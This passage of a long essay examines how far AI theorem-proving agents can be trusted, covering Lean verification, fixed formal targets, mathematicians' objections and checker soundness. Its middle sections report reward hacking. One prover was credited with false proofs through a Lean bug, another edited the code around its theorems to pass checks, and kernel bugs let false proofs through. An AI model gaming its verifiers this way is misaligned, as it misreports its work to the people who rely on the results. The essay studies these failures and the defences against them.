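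Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to describe tasks, such as Sudoku puzzles, that are much easier to check than to solve. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The main reason is that neural networks can learn a great deal from fast, accurate feedback on many attempts. He gives five conditions for this, and proving a given statement in Lean comes close to meeting all of them.

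| Wei's condition | Proving a given statement in Lean |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes: a proof that the kernel accepts, using only permitted axioms |
| Checking takes seconds | Usually, though very large proofs take much longer |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes, on enough computers |
| The check closely tracks the quality of the solution | Yes for validity, if the kernel is sound; no for interest or novelty |
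| Solutions are easy to rank | Each proof passes or fails, but a success rate over many examples gives a graded score |

The conditions are much harder to meet when the task is "find a question worth asking, and answer it", because people disagree about what counts as a good solution. Wei's law is therefore a strong reason to expect a lot from agents with narrow mandates, but a weaker reason to expect as much from agents with broad ones.

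It is also a claim about ability, and an agent can be very good at proving theorems without being safe to leave unsupervised. Wei observes that people have managed to optimize virtually anything they can measure. Such optimization can lead to reward hacking. De Moura warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning will exploit every shortcut, so he calls the soundness of the kernel essential for AI safety. His talk does not recommend that agents choose their own work. Comparator, the tool he presents for judging proofs, needs a statement to compare them with.

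### Free means, fixed ends

In the same talk, de Moura shows a small challenge of the kind that comparator can judge:

```
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

The solver has to replace the first `sorry` with a number and the second with a proof that the number is greater than 37. De Moura's solution uses 38, but a million would do just as well. The solver can pick any such number and any valid proof, but cannot change the 37. The same arrangement could govern research:

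1. The kernel establishes a formal statement, which is useful only if it means what people think it means and they want to know whether it is true.
2. An agent that sets its own targets can appear to do well by choosing trivial ones or by misstating hard ones, even if it has no intention of deceiving anyone.
3. People can vet a statement before anyone has a proof, and the vetting then serves every later attempt by any agent.
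4. Once people have fixed the statement, the agent's route to a proof makes no difference to whether the theorem holds.
5. Agents can therefore have complete freedom of method, as long as people fix the targets.

With complete freedom of method, an agent could invent new definitions and build a whole theory on the way to its target. Suppose it introduces "tame" graphs and gets the definition slightly wrong, so that the term covers some graphs it meant to exclude. If the final theorem does not mention tame graphs, the mistake might have made a proof harder to find, but it cannot have made the theorem false, because the kernel has checked every step against the definition as written. A reviewer needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

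Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository shows how people can fix targets on a large scale. Its developers built it as a benchmark and as a place where mathematicians can put questions to many AI systems at once. The repository does much of what the argument above requires, but the developers' paper, *Formal Conjectures*, does not discuss how much freedom agents should have, so the argument is again partly a reconstruction.

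The collection contains 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved problems. The other 2,994 are supporting statements, most of which test definitions. Besides the Erdős and OEIS problems, the collection also draws on Wikipedia, recent papers, the question-and-answer site MathOverflow, and the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of group theory problems. Each open conjecture appears in Lean next to a version in ordinary language.

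Contributors now draft most new statements with AI tools, but reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve each one. Mathlib maintainers and other experts audited the initial set before the first release in May 2025. The developers ask anyone who adds a definition to include some small theorems showing that it behaves as intended.

Known cases of an open problem can also help test whether the Lean definitions are correct. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians have settled every case below 668, which is the first open one. The repository can list the general conjecture alongside the known cases and the first open case. If a prover then disproved a known case, reviewers would suspect a mistake in the Lean definition.

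AlphaProof runs on new submissions before the reviewers accept them, and it regularly tries to prove or disprove statements already in the collection, since an unexpected success can reveal a misstatement. The developers also publish frozen versions and correct mistakes only in the next version, so everyone who uses a given version works with the same statements. If an agent settles an open conjecture, a person looks at the result again to see whether it answers the intended question.

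Even when the formal statement is right, a person still has to inspect the agent's answer. Some problems ask for a value, such as the smallest number with a certain property, and the agent has to supply both the value and the proof. Lean will accept a proof in which the agent defines its answer as "the smallest number with this property", so a person has to decide whether that counts as an answer.

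A statement written in advance is particularly useful when a result is surprising. *Formal Conjectures* describes two such cases from 2026, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure (roughly, a consistent way to describe it with complex numbers). Formal proofs confirmed both results against statements that were already in the repository, so nobody could have adjusted the statements to fit the proofs. OpenAI also used the repository's statement, with only minor technical changes, for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

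Wei similarly argues that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a thorough set of tests for a program. A vetted formal statement may take an expert hours to get right, but using it afterward takes very little effort.

One of Wei's examples also shows how much freedom a system has when its target is fixed. Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes candidate solutions and keeps improving the best ones, can search for the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. Its method doesn't have to work on any other problem, because the only goal is a good solution to this one. In ordinary machine learning, a method that works only on the examples used to develop it is a failure.

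Alperen Keles, whose blog Wei recommends, puts more emphasis on the person doing the verifying. Machines can check facts about a program, but which facts they check depends on that person, and he doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. If the same is true in mathematics, a formal target always reflects somebody's judgment about what matters. Setting the target in advance lets that person make the judgment before there is an impressive-looking result.

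The drawback of this approach is that agents can work only on questions that people have approved and, in practice, can express in Lean. More than half of the repository's statements are in number theory and combinatorics. The developers attribute this bias partly to gaps in Mathlib and partly to a preference for Erdős problems and famous conjectures. An agent that found a better question than the one on its list would have to ignore it or pass it on to a reviewer.

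An agent could propose targets even under fixed ends, because the argument only requires people to approve the targets, not think of them. The agent could put forward a hundred conjectures, and reviewers could admit the few that they understood and found interesting. It would then have much of the freedom of a broad mandate, until the reviewers could no longer keep up.

### A proof is a small part of research

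*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration signed by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The declaration attracted more than 7,000 further signatures within days. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems. They object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies are pursuing the proxy. They do not complain that the proofs are wrong.

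Applied to agents, their case looks like this:

1. The main goal of mathematical research is understanding, and a solved problem is valuable largely as a sign of it.
2. It used to be a reliable sign, because people could rarely solve a famous problem without finding new ideas. An agent can produce a proof without any person gaining those ideas.
3. Turning a proof into shared understanding takes people a long time. They give talks, simplify the argument, connect it to earlier work and teach it to students.
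4. Agents with a broad mandate can produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, and can use up problems from which people would have learned.
5. Cheap checking does nothing to solve this, so it is not a sufficient reason for a broad mandate.

The medallists supplied most of the premises, but the conclusion is a reconstruction, since they were writing about the conduct of companies and the future of their profession. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, likewise found less attention to methods in AI accounts of 11 problems than in human papers on the same problems.

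Tao makes the point about using up problems in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog. He compares how good open problems are now treated to mining a non-renewable resource. He says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, after centuries of sharing them.

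A person can learn from a problem without solving it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He looked at the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61) and then at the differences between those (12, 18, 24), which go up in equal steps. He didn't prove the theorem, but he discovered that if you start with the nth powers and keep taking differences, you eventually reach a row in which every number is n!.

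In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that understanding is inseparable from usefulness. He thinks mathematicians cannot just take questions from other people and return answers without reasons, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot figure out what they need to know.

If Cohn is right, fixed ends have a problem too. Reviewers can recognise a good conjecture because they have spent years working on related ones. If agents took over all of that work, the next generation of reviewers might be much worse at choosing targets.

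Some of the people who have done most to promote formal proof share these concerns. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that a formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it. One of their examples is Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a team was already formalizing when Math Inc. produced a version with AI in February 2026. The team found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and did the formalization themselves, still with plenty of help from AI.

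Nobody had seriously doubted Viazovska's theorem, so a formal version was valuable only for what people could do with it. Avigad and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, where the ordinary-language proof was mostly incomprehensible and the Lean version did a lot to settle whether the result was correct.

They consider a bad formalization of known results worse than none, because it could discourage good research, disrupt the practices that research depends on, and make the results harder to formalize properly later. This contradicts the idea that an agent's bad results do no harm. The kernel would not filter out a correct proof in an unusable form.

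Avigad and colleagues are open to giving agents plenty to do. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because both contributed to understanding and other mathematicians built on them. They look forward to AI systems that write formal proofs as they work, use Lean to discard bad reasoning, and draw on a large, well-made library.

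The concern with understanding does not clearly favour narrow mandates. "Prove this famous conjecture" is a very narrow mandate, and the kind of project that worries the medallists most. An agent with a broader mandate might simplify a known proof or look for a better definition. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", similar to what people have traditionally received for new proofs. An agent could also try to write such explanations, but Lean could not check whether it had succeeded.

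The mathematician Daniel Litt is more cheerful about a large supply of proofs. In his February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, he imagines a vast library of mathematics generated by superintelligent AIs. He expects to be doing the best work of his life in five years, with AI as a tool. Even if every proof in such a library were correct, people would have to decide which ones to read. Agents with broad mandates could put mathematicians in a similar position.

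Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) presents two mathematicians who agree that understanding is what matters. Timothy Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, points out that expertise has always been selective. Mathematicians routinely use theorems that they do not fully understand, and no one person can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups. He regards a machine-generated proof that Lean has verified as one more tool to build with. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, notes that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for producing papers efficiently.

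Nguyen's reply is the more damaging to the argument about mandates. If people can build successfully on theorems whose proofs nobody has read, it matters little that agents prove theorems faster than people can absorb them. But if Cohn is right, people who work that way will gradually lose track of which theorems they need.

### Where the views part

People holding the three views would treat AutoMath's result R(B_8, B_10) = 37, on a problem it chose itself, differently. If checking is enough, the program could record the theorem and move on as soon as Lean accepted a proof. If people should fix the ends, someone would first have to approve the formal statement, and would have rejected the versions that assumed the counting argument instead of proving it. Someone who cares mainly about understanding would want to know whether the argument taught anyone something they could use on other graphs.

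Which view is most convincing depends on five questions:

1. Can the checker withstand an agent that looks for its flaws? An agent under pressure to succeed may find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem.

2. Does the formal statement mean what people take it to mean? Fixing targets in advance helps only if reviewers catch most of the mistakes. If agents could translate questions into Lean reliably, there would be less reason to have a person approve each one.

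3. Are the results new, and are they worth having? Agents that choose their own problems might mostly prove things that are already known or that nobody wants to know. A broad mandate would then waste money and experts' time even if every proof were correct. The medallists' objection would lose some of its force if agents regularly found ideas that people went on to use.

4. How does the agent behave while it is working? Freedom of method is safe only if something other than the kernel limits what the agent can do along the way, and this applies whether or not people choose the problem.

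5. Would any of this carry over to experimental science? Wei points out that many scientific hypotheses are harder to verify than to propose. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", which call for proofs about what an AI system will do in the world, also depend on how much of the world people can describe precisely enough to prove things about it.

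## Can the checker withstand a prover that looks for its flaws?

If a false proof passes the automatic check, a prover trained by reinforcement learning earns the same reward for it as for a real one. The prover makes an enormous number of attempts during training, and it may need to find a flaw only a few times before the reward begins to reinforce exploiting it.

### False proofs in training

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model DeepSeek released in 2025, was sometimes credited with solving problems it had not proved, because of a bug in Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains how this happened. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for theorems that might finish the current goal. It fills the gap with a hidden `sorry`, and Lean normally prints a warning. In versions before 4.20.0, a certain type error in the same proof could make Lean stop before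 it printed the warning or passed the theorem to the kernel. Lean then reported no errors, and scoring software counted the problem as solved.

One of these proofs concerns Hadamard matrices, the grids of 1s and −1s that also appear in Formal Conjectures. The task, from the 2005 Putnam competition, is to show that if an n-by-n Hadamard matrix contains an a-by-b block of 1s, then ab is at most n. The model rewrote both sides of the inequality in another notation, called `apply?` on the result, and translated back, without making any argument about the matrix.

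Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happened. They ran the smaller version of DeepSeek's model on 659 Putnam problems, using a release of Lean that still had the bug. They listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled and threw out any proof that depended on `sorryAx`. They tried independent attempts and a tree search that breaks each problem into subgoals.

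| Method and attempts per problem | Apparent solutions | False | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts raised the number of apparent solutions by five, but the number that survived the audit rose by only one. The same audit found no such proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, and none from DeepSeek's model on three other benchmarks. These counts don't show how DeepSeek's model came to produce such proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat the behavior as part of a general problem, in which provers trained by reinforcement learning exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

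A team at the Chinese company Meituan saw reward hacking develop while training a prover with 560 billion parameters. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prover's pass rate jumped around the 80th step of reinforcement learning. The scoring software checked that the code compiled and that the target theorem was still there, unaltered, but it let the model edit everything else in the file. Provers need some of this freedom to add their own lemmas. But in Lean, a line above a theorem can change what the theorem's symbols mean, or add an axiom that makes it trivial to prove.

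The team wrote a program that breaks a Lean file into its grammatical parts and rejects the parts that models had used to cheat. The team then resumed training from step 80 with the new check. Afterward, it gave 1,024 training problems to the repaired model (at step 96) and to the one that had kept exploiting the loophole (at step 100).

| Proofs that passed | Exploiting model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
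| The code compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is also unaltered | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The file also contains no known trick | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The exploiting model produced far fewer valid proofs than the repaired one, although it scored much higher, and nearly perfectly, by the old standard. Of its 999 proofs that passed the old checks, 713 were fakes. The new check still rejected 203 of the repaired model's 702 proofs, perhaps because training had resumed from a point where the surge had already started. The new check can catch only the tricks that the team knew about.

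### Flaws outside the kernel, and how comparator deals with them

The kernel worked correctly in these cases. In the proofs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined, the theorem never reached the kernel. LongCat-Flash-Prover tampered with what surrounded the theorem, and the kernel then checked what was in the file.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that if a benchmark states its problems as theorems ending in `sorry`, a prover can cite one of those theorems as if somebody had proved it. Their automatic checks also flagged 199 unsound axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems released by DeepSeek. The `native_decide` tactic settles a question by compiling and running a program and accepting its output. The proof then depends on Lean's whole compiler, and people have used compiler bugs to derive `False`.

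The security company Trail of Bits found another example while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a very short proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The proof relied on a bug in the function Lean uses to extract part of a string. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. It was outside the kernel, but anyone who relied on the check marks would have believed the proof.

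Comparator guards against most of these problems. The user supplies a challenge file with the trusted statement, a solution file with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. In the example on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, the list contains only the three standard ones. The software index ecosyste.ms reproduces the steps that follow:

1. Comparator compiles the challenge file in a sandbox that can read the computer's files but can write almost nowhere.
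2. It exports the result, again in a sandbox.
3. It does the same with the solution file.
4. It checks that everything the trusted statement refers to is identical in the two exports.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It runs the exported solution through the kernel again.

The fourth step exposes whether a prover has changed the meaning of a symbol, as LongCat-Flash-Prover could. The fifth step catches a hidden `sorry`, an added axiom or a use of `native_decide`. The last step makes sure the theorem reaches the kernel.

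Rute (2025) had called for a tool like this on Lean's discussion forum in May 2025. He did not want it to rely on the `#print axioms` command, which is part of Lean's user interface and could have bugs of its own.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Comparator's last step is only as reliable as the kernel, and in July 2026 the kernel accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

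On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of a conjecture, produced with the help of AI. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), it contained no `sorry` and passed both the official kernel and nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker, written in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`. Every statement follows from `False`, so the same bug could have been used to "prove" the conjecture too. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

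The mistake was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its objects. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, an object can contain another structure that holds more objects of the same type, as when a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type. Types can also have parameters, such as the kind of object a list holds. If a parameter played no part in the data itself, it dropped out of the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the argument supplied for it. An ill-typed argument could then lead to a proof of `False`.

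De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic, whose rules do not allow such a term. Ordinary use could not trigger the bug, because Lean's frontend, which turns what people type into terms, checks the parameter and catches the error. A proof could bypass that check only through metaprogramming, in which a Lean program sends a definition straight to the kernel. The bug therefore casts little doubt on existing proofs by people, but an AI prover can also use metaprogramming.

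Nanoda had also accepted the proof, which was more worrying. It did check the parameter, but an unrelated bug meant that it didn't check one of the names inside a term. The proof put a term that the old nanoda would accept in the place that the official kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the kernel bug was reported, but the version of nanoda that accepted the proof was a week old. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggests that both bugs were found at the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

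A second checker is not much use if it has the same mistakes as the first. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official one. The checker also had the July bug, because its code for inductive types was translated from the official code. Nanoda's flaw was different, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the Collatz proof.

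Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more bugs, using an AI that specializes in cybersecurity. The AI found more programming mistakes in the kernel, and de Moura lists six fixes for them. All of the mistakes required metaprogramming, and nanoda caught every one. A second postmortem, on this search, followed on 24 August.

### Is it worth storing proofs?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written two days after Gopinathan's report, that the trouble goes back to Lean's design. Isabelle follows an approach that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s. "Theorem" is a protected data type, and only the kernel's functions, which apply the rules of logic, can create a value of that type. Any theorem a program holds must therefore have been derived by those rules, so the system doesn't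 need to keep the proof.

Lean does keep the proof, as a term, and one of the usual reasons is that other programs can then check it independently. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. In July, an error did get past the main kernel, and an independent checker missed it too.

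Paulson also argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. In Isabelle and its relatives, people construct inductive types from a few simple axioms. This is laborious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake there cannot lead to a contradiction. Lean's kernel has the rules for inductive types built in, and the July bug was in that part of the kernel. He adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. If soundness is the main concern, he recommends two smaller systems, HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light.

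De Moura defended proof terms in his postmortem while answering a different suggestion, that Lean should restrict metaprogramming. He thinks such a restriction would achieve nothing, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad terms by itself, whatever the rest of Lean has done, and it has to do so in a separate process, which proof terms make possible.

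The evidence soon went against Paulson on the value of a second checker. Nanoda caught all the kernel bugs found in the search with OpenAI, although people had gone looking for these bugs, and none was an error in a proof that anybody relied on. Stored proofs also have a particular advantage when the author is an AI, because the recipient can check a file of terms without running any of the author's code. In Milner's approach, a proof is normally a program that the recipient has to run.

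Paulson has a stronger case on the size of the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) considers the theory behind nested inductive types sound but concedes that the code for them involves some hairy bookkeeping. In August he released a tool that builds every kind of inductive type in Lean out of five basic ones, with proofs that the results follow the right rules. This is much the kind of work Paulson had in mind. Lean's developers are also simplifying the logic to make checkers easier to write.

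### Kernels with a proof of consistency

Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it could never accept a false theorem. On 30 July, he started by asking Claude for a version of nanoda that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. He abandoned it and turned to proving a checker correct once and for all.

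The result was con-leche. In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that it came with the latest release of Lean. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof, under close supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type t corresponds to a set [t] and each term e to an object [e], and if con-leche accepts e as having type t, then [e] is a member of [t]. The type `False` corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would have to correspond to a member of the empty set.

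This rules out mistakes like the one in July, but it depends on the set theory being consistent, among other things. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This is less circular than it may look, because a faulty proof would have got through only by exploiting a bug in that kernel, and anyone can also check the proof with nanoda.

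Con-leche is a Lean program, so a bug in Lean's compiler or in the code that handles large numbers could still make it give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to both go wrong in the same way on the same proof.

Lean's new command `lake check` exports a project and runs it through the official kernel again, inside a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also uses nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and Carneiro's checker, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if something corrupts its memory. Carneiro is still working to verify his checker. Lean 4 had two complete checkers when Carneiro's paper came out in 2024, and by December 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36.

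### Do agents attack Lean without being asked?

Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. He therefore considers the danger theoretical, but he thought the bugs serious enough to spend the summer working on a verified checker.

Breitner has in mind an agent that is supposed to prove a theorem but decides to look for a bug in the kernel instead. The training cases seem to contradict him because nobody asked DeepSeek's model to use the `apply?` bug or LongCat-Flash-Prover to tamper with its files, but neither model attacked the kernel. LongCat-Flash-Prover took advantage of careless scoring, and DeepSeek's model repeated a pattern that happened to work. Reinforcement learning had also pushed both provers toward a single score.

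The Collatz disproof comes closer to that, because it needed two specific bugs at once. De Moura does not report what Kumar asked the AI to do, so the case is not clear evidence that an agent would do this unprompted. It does show that by July 2026 a person working with AI could produce a proof that got past the official kernel and a slightly outdated second one. If a training run had rewarded anything those two checkers accepted, a capable enough model might have exploited the same bugs.

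### Buzzard's four questions and the Riemann hypothesis

"Checked in Lean" can mean anything from a blue check mark to a full set of independent tests. In his November post on Xena, Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one by an AI. He was writing about OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, of which he says about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI has had to retract three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. For many of the papers with Lean code, nobody had yet asked all four questions, although Buzzard had no reason to think they would fail.

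A much bigger test came eight days later, on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, dozens of people had tested it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gave a positive answer to each of Buzzard's questions.

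**Is the formal statement right?** The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Alpöge's code built only on Mathlib, so nobody had to study new definitions to understand the theorem's statement.

Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. They all got the same export file, the raw list of definitions and proof terms, so everyone who went on to check the proof was checking the same thing.

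**Does the code prove that statement?** A community member wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement.

The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers that other people wrote in various programming languages all accepted the exported proof. They read the export file, which is inert, so any malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

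A false proof would have had to pass all of these tests. An exploit of a programming mistake in the official kernel, like the one in the Collatz disproof, would also have had to work on the verified checkers and the independent ones. People could be sure the theorem was true without trusting Alpöge or the AI, or reading the 17 million lines.

The hypothesis was an ideal case, because its statement had been in Mathlib long before there was a proof. If an agent chooses its own problem, someone may have to write the challenge file afterward, perhaps by extracting the statement from the agent's code, and the first question becomes much harder to answer.

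### The cost of checking

Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. It executes roughly 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel, so the proof of consistency did not require a slower checker.

Compiling takes far more computing power, because the computer has to rerun every tactic, including long searches, to rebuild the terms that the kernel checks. This is why Buzzard needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory for the Fermat proof. He had told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile.

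Even checking alone becomes difficult for the largest projects. One Lean repository, for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, has over 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura acknowledged in October that the current way of running outside checkers does not scale to developments of this size. Checking them requires a more compact file format and a way to recheck only what has changed. Five weeks later, volunteers managed to run several checkers on the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, using computers that community members provided.

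A famous theorem attracts that kind of help, but a routine result from an agent usually will not. Running the tests on most proofs takes very little computing compared with the search that found them. The OpenAI papers suggest that people willing to run the tests and confirm the statement are scarcer than computing power. An agent with a broad mandate could produce proofs much faster than people can do this work, unless most of the procedure is automated.

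### What remains to be trusted

Even after every test that the Lean community ran on the Riemann proof, people still have to trust things such as the consistency of set theory, the export file, the tools that compare statements, and the compilers and hardware. They also have to trust that the statement means what it should. Using several checkers written in different languages greatly reduces the risk from compilers, but they all read the same export file.

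The case for letting agents choose their own problems assumed that a theorem holds if the kernel accepts its proof. After July 2026, that assumption is too simple for a prover that might look for bugs. A safer one is that the theorem holds if several up-to-date checkers, at least one of them verified, accept the proof from an inert file, using only the standard axioms. This test would have rejected proofs that exploited any of the kernel bugs in de Moura's postmortem. The scoring software that Meituan started with was much less strict, so a high pass rate in training is little evidence that the proofs are correct until someone has audited them.

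A false theorem that passed con-leche, con-ron and a current nanoda would overturn this judgment. It would point to a flaw in something they share, such as the export format or the logic itself, and more checkers of the same kind would not help. It would also matter if an agent working on an ordinary problem, without being told to look for bugs, submitted a proof that exploited a bug in the kernel. Other checkers might well catch it, but Breitner's theoretical danger would then be a practical one, and relying on a single kernel would no longer be reasonable even for routine results. It would be reassuring if a long training run was scored with comparator and several kernels and a later audit found no false proofs.

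## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

These two lines of Lean, adapted from an example that Buzzard gives on Xena, look like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ for natural numbers x, y and z. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because compiling a statement checks that it is well formed, not that it is true. An agent allowed to prove or disprove it could disprove it in one step. The kernel would correctly accept that disproof, but it would have no bearing on Fermat's Last Theorem. To repair the statement, its author has to require x, y and z to be positive.

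Lean's arithmetic causes other mistakes. A Lean function has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib returns a default where mathematicians would call an expression undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of −1. Natural numbers cannot go below zero, so 2 − 3 is also 0. Dividing one natural number by another drops the remainder, so 3/2 is 1.

In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) describes an error he missed that came from the last of these conventions. A project on the prime number theorem needed an inequality containing n^(3/2). GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated it into Lean, and Tao approved the translation because it compiled and looked right. But Lean treated 3/2 as a division of natural numbers, so the term meant n¹. AlphaProof proved the misstated inequality very quickly, whereas a person might have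 wondered why it was so easy.

Tao considers this a minor setback, because the inequality was a step toward a larger theorem, and whoever tried to use it later would have found that it didn't fit. Errors in intermediate steps are found this way as long as the final theorem is stated properly. But when an agent settles an open problem, the problem's statement is usually the final theorem. No later step depends on it, so a mistake can go unnoticed until somebody reads the statement carefully.

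### Erdős #124: the easier of two questions

At the end of November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that proves theorems in Lean, solved Erdős problem 124. The first posts in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread Nguyễn (2025) started on Lean's discussion forum, reported that Aristotle had solved the problem by itself and asked whether this was a big deal.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers, all at least 3, called bases. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the question is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of entries from a list of their powers, using each entry at most once. Erdős asked this for any set of bases d for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

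The question has two versions, which start the list of powers at different points. The version that Aristotle proved includes each base's zeroth power, so the list for 3, 4 and 7 is 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The harder version leaves out the 1s, and possibly more of the small powers. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, because sums of powers of even bases, for example, would all be even.

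The easier version follows from Brown's criterion. With the list sorted from smallest to largest, if the entries so far can make every number up to their total, S, and the next entry x is at most S + 1, then the entries including x can make every number up to S + x. So it is enough to show that each entry is at most one more than the total of those before it. For a base d, the powers smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the smaller entries add up to at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

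Without the 1s, each base contributes less and the inequality can fail. For 3, 4 and 7 the list would start at 3, so no sum could equal 1, 2 or 5. A proof would have to show that such gaps eventually stop, which is a different and harder problem.

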